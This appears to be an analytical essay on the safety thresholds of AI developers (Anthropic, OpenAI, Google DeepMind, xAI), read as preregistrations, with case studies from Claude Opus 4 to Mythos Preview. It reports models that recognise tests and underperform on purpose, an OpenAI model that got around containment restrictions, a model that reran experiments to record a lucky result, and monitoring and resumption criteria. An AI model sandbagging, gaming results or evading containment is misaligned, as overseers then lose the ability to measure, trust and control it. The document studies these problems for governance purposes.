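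A registry cannot help if the model behaves differently during a test. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour. Suppose a model could solve 30% of the tasks in the worked example but deliberately failed half of those. Its measured rate would be 15%, and it would meet the criterion of 13 or fewer successes about 35% of the time, even though its true ability was well above the limit.

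The developer can at least decide in advance how to handle the possibility that the model recognises it is being tested. The plan might require some tasks that look like ordinary work, and treat the whole test as inconclusive if the model does much better on those than on the others, or if its written reasoning mentions being tested in more than a stated share of tasks. The second check would miss a model that recognised the test without writing that down.

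## The thresholds AI developers have set in advance

The policies that AI developers have published contain few details of this kind. They follow a simpler design, which METR (then called ARC Evals) promoted in September 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that same month. Under this design, a developer names a dangerous capability, says which safeguards a model with that capability would need, and tests its models often enough to notice the capability in time. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer stops until they are.

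People call these if-then commitments. A company might promise that if a model can help a biology student make a dangerous virus, then the company will block such help and protect the model's files from theft before release. These commitments appealed partly because people who disagreed about how soon such a model would arrive could still agree on what to do when it did.

Developers test only at intervals, so they need a margin below each threshold. Under its first policy, Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and at least every three months. It also wanted a buffer of a sixfold increase between the tested model and the threshold, so that a model should not pass the threshold unnoticed between tests. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place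 before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts.

Other companies soon wrote their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had one by late 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

### Thresholds in words

Most capability thresholds are written descriptions of what a model can do. In the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, one threshold covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The policy's example of a basic background is a science degree. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold for models that give novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools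 available in 2021. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework covered models that would help people with low or moderate resources enough to add severe expected harm.

None of these descriptions specifies how much help is too much. If 5% of beginners succeed at a set of laboratory tasks without AI and 25% succeed with it, nearly everyone would call the help significant. If 9% succeed with it, one employee could call the help significant because the success rate almost doubled, and another could disagree because 91% still failed. The result of Active Site's trial was likewise inconclusive by one reasonable standard and a clear pass by another.

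Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon is more exact. It concerns a model that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic explains in footnotes that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, that there might be hundreds of such experts in the world, and that the weapon could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These notes rule out some convenient readings, such as comparing a new model with last month's. Employees still have to judge whether the model could do an expert's job, and no team can test that by building the weapon.

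### Thresholds in numbers

A few thresholds contain numbers. Anthropic has one for models that could automate AI research, and a model can meet it in either of two ways. One is being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost.

The other way is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because of automated research. Anthropic counts progress by multiplication. In its example, a developer uses three times as much computing power each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

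9 × 9 = 81

The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase and that the trend would lead to still faster progress.

Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that AI could double the speed of research without meeting the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to 9. The tools would have doubled the rate by fitting two years' progress into one, but the pace would be no faster than before, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

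Anthropic does not say which measure of overall capability has to speed up, and its threshold covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one that it observes. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. Counting expectations lets a company act before it is too late, but outsiders can't check an expectation as they could check a score.

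OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement also includes a numerical speed criterion. A company can reach the threshold either by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months, or by building an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. If automation tripled a company's speed of progress, the company would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but would not meet OpenAI's speed criterion.

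xAI published the plainest cut-offs, in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. To deploy a model, the company required it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted queries in its tests, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. The model also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

Anyone can tell whether 4% is less than 5%, so these criteria leave less room for argument once the result is in. But they limit a model's behavior rather than its capabilities, so a model that knew how to make a virus would pass if it usually refused to explain. At an answer rate of 4%, someone who made 20 different requests would have about a 56% chance of getting at least one answer, if the results were independent. A precise criterion can also be undemanding. A model could lie in 49% of the test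 cases and still meet the limit on lying.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter kind of numerical rule for monitoring models in training. When the company's automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Unlike most of the larger thresholds, this rule covers uncertain cases, and it resolves them against the answer the company would prefer, as in a non-inferiority trial.

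### Six questions for four policies

A complete if-then commitment would specify which capability matters, which test will detect it, what score will count, who decides, what happens then, and what would lift the restriction. The details below come from Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of April 2026 and xAI's of August 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework.

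| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which capability? | Help with chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Help with biological or chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Help with weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Help with weapons or cyberattacks; loss of control |
| Which test? | Not fixed | Not fixed | Early-warning evaluations, not fixed | Restricted queries; MASK |
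| What score? | None for weapons; double the rate of progress for research | None for weapons; a fifth of the time for self-improvement | None | Under 1 in 20 answered; under 1 in 2 lies |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies | The company |
| What follows? | Stronger safeguards and a published risk analysis; delay in some cases | Safeguards before release, and at the top level during development too | Stronger security and limits on deployment | More safeguards before deployment |
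| What lifts the restriction? | A strong argument that the risk is contained, or the loss of a lead over rivals | Safeguards that leaders judge sufficient | Safeguards that the company judges adequate | A result below the cut-off |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open up new ones. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards such a model would need, as the online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out soon after the framework was published.

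Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", but its employees make them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, welcomes the new levels but criticises the thin governance section and limited accountability to outsiders.

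Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the company's Risk Reports and decide what to do about them. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust must both approve a report if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers would create much the same risk anyway.

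Outside review is required if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can also demand a review of any report, though the company may keep that review private. Reviewers get a fuller version of the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the chief executive may decide before they finish.

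The policies are weakest on the resumption criterion, the condition under which a paused activity may restart. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, arguing that less careful rivals could carry on. It now promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will resume when it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival's progress could therefore end the delay even if no one had made the model safer.

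Anthropic also promises that if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards, as best it can judge, and delay until it does. In other cases it remains free to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so. OpenAI's criteria for resuming are no more exact. When it put its largest planned training run on hold in August 2026, it said it would "establish more evidence of alignment" before resuming, without saying how much.

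### What governments require

Governments have asked developers to define thresholds since May 2024, when 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies agreed to state the point at which severe risks would become intolerable unless reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds.

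The European Union asks for more measurement in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which describes how developers can comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. A signatory must set out how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It must normally define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on what models can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also allow a safety margin for errors in its assessment.

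Signing the code is optional, but the AI Act is binding, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine developers under these rules in August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code's requirement that thresholds be measurable goes further than most company policies, although the companies still choose the measure and the level.

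California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must follow its own framework, and must publish and explain any important change within 30 days. It can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

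Neither state specifies which test a developer must use or what score is too high. Their laws mainly turn a company's own promises into enforceable duties, and as with preregistered studies, vaguer promises are easier to keep. A company that published a pass mark could be penalized for ignoring it, but one that promised only to assess "significant" help could defend almost any decision.

The new rules have led some companies to write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It covers harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU code requires every signatory to assess. OpenAI had left persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025, so the law seems to have widened the list of dangers that the company assesses under a published framework.

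### How far the policies resemble preregistrations

Read as plans for an experiment, these policies describe the concern and the response, but rarely the outcome measure or the success criterion. They usually don't specify the number of tasks, how answers will be scored, or the minimum effort at elicitation. OpenAI's staff set indicator scores for their automated tests in advance, but the framework doesn't list them. The scores may restrain the staff, but outsiders can't use them to check a decision.

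Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks for a strong argument instead. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what such an argument looks like. The section on AI systems that might act against their developers' intentions makes eight main claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Readers can usefully challenge each claim separately, but Anthropic didn't have to say beforehand what evidence would make it abandon one.

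The company's first policy was closer to a preregistration. It specified evaluations in advance and reserved 1% of computing power for elicitation. In October 2024, the company reviewed how well it had followed that policy (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some placeholder tasks. Some tests lacked basic elicitation methods, such as keeping the best of several attempts, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged the risk from these departures minimal, although the missing elicitation could have lowered the scores.

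Anthropic then stopped fixing its evaluations in advance, explaining that its best tests changed too often. Instead, it required an argument that a model was far enough from a threshold, which at least put the burden of proof on the developer. By February 2026 the company found that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research took judgements "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. That rule was sensible because the company no longer had to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold before doing the extra work.

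The policies are dated, like registered plans, and readers can compare old versions with new ones. Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026, with a log of the changes. Researchers can usually finish a plan before they have any results, but a developer revises its policy while its staff use and test the models every day. The date on the policy doesn't show what the staff already knew. Clinical trials solve this problem by keeping the people who change the plan blind to the results, but developers have no equivalent.

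One of Anthropic's internal goals comes closer to a preregistration than any of its capability thresholds. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the wording of this goal, which the company set on February 19, 2026, with a deadline of January 1, 2027. The goal was for staff to find ways around the filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The company said how it would compare the two sets of findings and that it had "moderate confidence" of success.

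In October Anthropic reported that it had met the goal with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run between April and September. Readers can check that claim against the goal's original wording, which required the internal findings to be "more substantial in aggregate". This left Anthropic to decide how many small weaknesses counted as much as one large one.

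## What happened when AI systems neared the thresholds

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, and gave Opus 4 stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. These safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), are meant to prevent people from using a model to make weapons and from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic's policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the policy also required them if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below that threshold. An unclear result therefore counted against the developer, as it does in a non-inferiority trial.

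### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. In its risk analysis, Anthropic treated scores up to 2.8 times those of the internet-only group as indicating an acceptable risk, and scores at least 5 times those of that group as indicating a significant additional risk.

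The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. The Opus 4 group's average was 2.53 times that of the internet-only group, which was within the acceptable range. All the participants also made critical mistakes. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

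That was the right reading of such a small trial. The average scores for the internet-only group and the Opus 4 group each had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the true averages were 12% and 76%, the model would have multiplied scores by 6.3. If they were 38% and 50%, it would have multiplied them by only 1.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but a measured multiple of 2.53 could not show that the true multiple was below 2.8.

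Anthropic had set lines for other tests too, and they pointed in different directions.

| Test | Line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times acceptable, 5 times or more a significant risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task | Below 0.50 rules the threshold out, above 0.80 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second long virology task | The same | 0.72 | 0.64 |
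| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

The company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts on the virology questions with images, and Anthropic had released it with the older safeguards, so that threshold no longer determined which safeguards a model needed. On the two long virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored in the range that Anthropic had set for further evaluation. Anthropic kept the older safeguards for Sonnet 4 because it had helped people less in the planning trial and because Deloitte's specialists found it clearly weaker than Opus 4. These were sensible reasons, but staff had to weigh the tests against one another after seeing the scores.

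Anthropic guarded against one cause of falsely low results by testing several versions of each model during training and giving the decision-makers the scores that any version had achieved. A separate internal team then criticised the findings before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

The safeguards cost money and can inconvenience users. Automated filters check users' questions and the model's answers, which takes extra computing power and sometimes blocks harmless questions. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which would slow a thief copying the model's weights. It had started this work after Sonnet 3.7, before it had a model that needed the safeguards. The company reserved the right to remove them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but in February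 2026 it was still using and improving them.

### A narrower security standard

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in what it called a "minor revision". The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

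Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from someone bypassing the filters than from someone stealing the weights. Only a few employees might be capable of stealing them, so the company thought they hardly affected the risk. For the AI research threshold, the main danger was a model sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require stealing the weights.

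Critics replied that the change might exclude a large share of the technical staff, depending on how many people had access to the systems that process the weights. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a standard that leaves out many employees may also protect less well against outsiders. Critics also suspected that Anthropic had changed the standard because it could not meet the old one in time.

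One reply to the critics was that a company learns more about a risk as a launch approaches, and may honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. That is possible, but outsiders cannot tell whether this happened or the company lowered the standard because it could not meet it. Anthropic reported the change and the reason for it, but critics noted that it did not explain the timing. Anthropic could have settled most of the dispute by stating whether its security met the old standard on May 13.

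### When the research tests stopped working

Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify ASL-3 and would only prompt further tests. The company added a threshold for automated AI research, which it split in two in March 2025. A model would meet the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. The same revision dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, which Anthropic explained by saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups.

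Staff tested for the lower research threshold with programming and machine-learning tasks that a competent researcher should be able to do. A model that failed them could not fully replace a researcher, but one that passed still might not be able to, because the job involves much more than short, well-defined tasks.

In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had roughly reached the cutoffs the company had set for ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold. The company therefore relied mainly on its impressions of how the model handled long, complicated work, and on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6, using the software available then or soon afterwards, could replace an entry-level researcher. Some thought it could with powerful enough software. In one test of how much a model could speed up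 a program, experimental software had more than doubled the speedup, from 190 times to 427 times. An evaluation using only Anthropic's usual software would have missed this gain.

Anthropic asked METR to review its argument. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. They had several objections to the survey:

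- Its title and opening lines told employees that the company would use it to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.
- The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".
- Five employees at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant.

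The third objection is the most damaging. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen the lowest answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%". METR also learned that one of the five never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct its report.

The follow-up was also one-sided, because staff checked the answers that suggested danger but not the ones that suggested safety. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their minds, although it had only summaries of the conversations. METR relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it was published without redactions,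 including its criticism.

The blogger thezvi similarly concluded in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the release was probably acceptable, but that the system for deciding such things had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, a rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

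Anthropic's explanation was partly about the thresholds themselves. It had hoped that crossing one would be a clear event it could use to persuade governments and other developers to act, but it found the levels it had set in advance "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies did not resolve the matter, because more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies ended. Anthropic had applied the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

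Anthropic's two further reasons were that governments had become less interested in regulating AI safety and that a single company could not achieve some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that its own highest standard of security for model weights was not currently possible. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

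Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. GovAI points to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. The 2023 version limited this exception to an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, but Anthropic broadened it in 2024. Many readers believed the commitment was binding, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them.

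GovAI also describes how the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, since doing so would have obliged the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause. A strict consequence can bias the measurement meant to trigger it, especially when the people who would face that consequence also judge whether the evidence is good enough.

Its reviewers were critical of the new version at first but became more positive, mainly because Anthropic now has to publish regular Risk Reports. They thought it better to drop a commitment openly than to keep one the company would not honour. They still regretted losing the signal a pause would have sent, since Anthropic will attract far less attention by admitting to high risk in a report while defending a release. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards.

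Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the lower research threshold, which had been difficult to rule out for Opus 4.6. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in detail that it had reduced the risks from a misaligned model to an acceptable level. Under version 3.0, no research threshold applies until a model can dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic had already promised sabotage reports for its strongest models, and these reports address some of the same issues, so the practical loss was smaller than the change in wording suggests.

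### Claude Mythos Preview

On the day version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic gave its employees an early version of a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, a precaution it had never taken before.

Mythos Preview passed nearly all of Anthropic's cutoffs for automated research tasks, and the company concluded that these tasks no longer provided evidence that a model was below the threshold. It surveyed 18 employees, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. This time the company did not ask them to clarify their answers, though it suspected that the numbers would fall if it did.

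Five such answers out of 18 would have been awkward under the old policy, but they mattered much less under the new one because the remaining threshold was far higher. After talking to employees and watching how their work was going, the Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. The company admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, but it published examples of the model's failures. In one, which resembled p-hacking, the model ran about 160 experiments, most of them repeats of the same code, in search of a lucky measurement, and recorded an unusually fast one as a new best.

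Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving overall. The gains from Mythos Preview were above the earlier trend, which could have meant that AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic attributed them to other causes and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The cause of an acceleration matters, since hiring more people or buying more computers would also produce one. But a company that chooses its explanation after the measurement can excuse almost any result, as Biogen's account of its failed trial showed. A firmer rule would specify beforehand what evidence would establish that something other than AI was responsible.

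Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so the company gave it only to a small number of partners to use for defence. No threshold required this costly decision. Anthropic's policy had never set a formal one for cyberattacks, and the company said explicitly that the decision did not come from the policy.

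### A threshold that many models already met

Mythos Preview also exposed a problem with the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. As written in version 3.0, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team of experts. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this because they made experts more productive in general. The company said it had not meant this and would probably revise the wording.

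ConductAtlas' *Provision record* traces the current test of whether a model could replace scarce experts to version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That version took effect on May 26, 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic RSP v3.3 Takes Effect May 26* (2026).

This is a clear case of changing a criterion after seeing the result, though Anthropic handled it fairly well. It announced the problem before fixing it and explained how it had interpreted the old wording in the meantime. An earlier version of its policy had described a similar standard, which suggests that the interpretation was not invented after the fact. And a threshold that dozens of models meet by speeding up ordinary work is useless as a warning. Still, the new threshold is higher than the old one read literally, and Anthropic, which gained from the change, was the only party that had to approve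 it.

Judging the new threshold has not been simple either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means crucial insights like those of a world-leading specialist. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert had yet given any model a 4. In another exercise, teams of biologists with help from AI specialists had 16 hours to find a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell which teams included plant-disease specialists, and the best team without one beat one of the teams with one. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

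The first result suggests that the model could not replace a rare expert, while the second suggests that it nearly could for some tasks. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, citing the model's lack of original ideas and its tendency to make mistakes that only specialists would catch. It still restricted access to advanced biology for most users, which suggests it was not entirely sure.

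In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Neither term has a number attached, so readers can't tell how much the estimate rose.

Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the research threshold, because the company had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and because the model was not close to replacing its researchers. METR's test results were consistent with this conclusion. Ten weeks later, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. The declaration does not contradict the earlier conclusion, because it was based on expectations about future models, but it shows how much the outcome depended on a forecast.

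### OpenAI's pause and resumption

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped its staff from using a model built for long tasks after the model got around restrictions meant to contain it. The company had then spent some weeks building a new monitoring system before it restored limited access.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the monitoring on. It reported that the monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and that staff judged everything it missed to be low severity. In the weeks after access resumed, the company saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

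Critics objected that OpenAI had never published a standard for resuming. The company followed a procedure that included a review by a safety committee, but outsiders could not tell what result would have kept the model switched off. The critics saw the same gap in OpenAI's framework, which halts development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI also tested the monitoring on some of the incidents that had prompted the company to build it. Such a test can show that the company fixed the problems it knew about, but it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch new ones. A resumption criterion written during the pause could have addressed both weaknesses. For example, OpenAI could have promised to restore access only after showing that the monitoring caught more than 95% of serious misbehaviour in situations its engineers had not used. The monitoring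 would then have had to catch all of 59 independent new cases, because a system that catches exactly 95% would do that only 4.8% of the time. If it had missed even one, OpenAI would have needed to test more.

The day after this announcement, OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, which happened while it was testing a model's hacking ability with the new safeguards deliberately left off. A resumption criterion therefore has to specify where the safeguards must be running, as well as requiring them to pass an evaluation.

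The pause was a sacrifice for the company, whose staff wanted to use the model. But the model's behavior prompted it, and no capability threshold was involved. The same seems true of the training run OpenAI put on hold in August.

### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

No model is known to have crossed OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement, but critics already think that both of its criteria come far too late. One is met after "several months" of progress at five times the 2024 rate. If that means six months, the company will have made as much progress as in two and a half years at the 2024 rate before it has to stop. The other is an AI agent better than human research scientists, and waiting for one would also leave little time to prepare.

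The critics also doubt that anyone could measure the speed of progress. OpenAI does not define a generation of models or say how to compare one with another. The critics cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how long training algorithms take to double in efficiency, with a 95% range from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If one of the best-studied trends in the field is uncertain by a factor of three, a company could argue for a long time about whether progress had sped up. This objection applies even more to Anthropic's threshold, because a twofold change might not stand out against that much uncertainty, while OpenAI's fivefold change probably would.

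Two further complaints concern who decides. For its model GPT-5.5, OpenAI had outside organisations test for biological and cyber risks, and for deliberate underperformance, but none tested for self-improvement. Its framework also lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge this publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and judge for itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

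One critic proposed instead that development stop when AI agents could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by METR and judged by an independent body. The critic admitted that two months was somewhat arbitrary, but people could check the figure and object to it before anyone had a commercial reason to dispute it.

### Anthropic's pause on releases

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This tells outsiders what has to change, but it becomes a criterion for resuming releases only if the company also commits to a test and a result, such as how many hours experts must spend attacking the filters without getting through. Otherwise the company could count any improvement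 as enough once it wanted to release a model.

### Which changes came after the results

Anthropic revised its criteria much more often as its models improved. The first version of its policy lasted 13 months, while the company revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months. The dates help show which changes Anthropic made before it knew a result and which it made afterward.

| Date | What changed | What the company already knew |
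|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | It dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Its next models might need ASL-3 |
| May 2025 | The security standard covered fewer insiders | Opus 4 was eight days from release |
| February 2026 | The lower research threshold disappeared | Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the lines for ruling it out |
| February 2026 | The promise to pause disappeared | No model had yet forced the company to choose between pausing and breaking the promise |
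| April 2026 | The remaining research threshold got new wording | Staff had used Mythos Preview for five weeks |
| May 2026 | The threshold for new kinds of weapon got new wording | Mythos Preview met the old wording, read literally |

Dropping the promise to pause was the only change that clearly came before the result that would have tested it, and even then Anthropic could see such a result approaching. Anthropic made the other changes when its staff already knew a good deal about the model concerned. That timing does not make the changes dishonest, and some made the policy clearer or broader. The April version, for instance, let a model meet the research threshold by replacing the company's researchers, not only by doubling the pace of progress. But the people who rewrote the criteria were not blinded to the results, so the dates alone cannot rule out that the results influenced them.

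Among these cases, a capability threshold clearly led to burdensome action once, when Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold. Anthropic had the safeguards nearly ready, its policy put the burden of proof on the company, and it could comply by releasing the model with filters instead of withholding it. The decisions that delayed or withheld a model, such as keeping Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI's pause in July, had other causes. No company in these cases stopped developing a model because a test result had crossed a threshold the company had published beforehand.

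## The case for and against fixing AI safety criteria in advance

No model had yet required Anthropic to pause when the company dropped its promise to do so. Some critics conclude that developers should have less freedom to revise their criteria. Holden Karnofsky, who according to GovAI led the development of the version of the policy without the promise, thinks the promise was a mistake from the start. Both sides worry that people will talk themselves into the answer they want, but they disagree about which rules make this more likely.

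### Reasons to fix the criteria early

A developer's staff judge a model after spending months and a great deal of money on it, and most would like to find it safe. If they can also decide at that point how much help to a beginner counts as "significant", they can get the answer they want without misreporting anything. Anyone who sets a limit for Active Site's laboratory trial today, for example, can choose whether the results pass, but nobody could have known before the trial began which limit would suit the AI companies.

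Outsiders also need to see a criterion early for their criticism to improve it. Suppose a developer announces in January that it will compare two groups of ten people in June and treat any multiple below 2.8 as acceptable. In February, a statistician can point out that a comparison this small can barely distinguish a multiple of 2.8 from one of 5, and the developer can recruit more people. If the statistician first raises the problem in July, when the developer has a result it likes and a launch date, the criticism will look like an objection to the result.

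Publishing a criterion also lets outsiders notice later changes to it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and critics could question the change only because the old wording was public.

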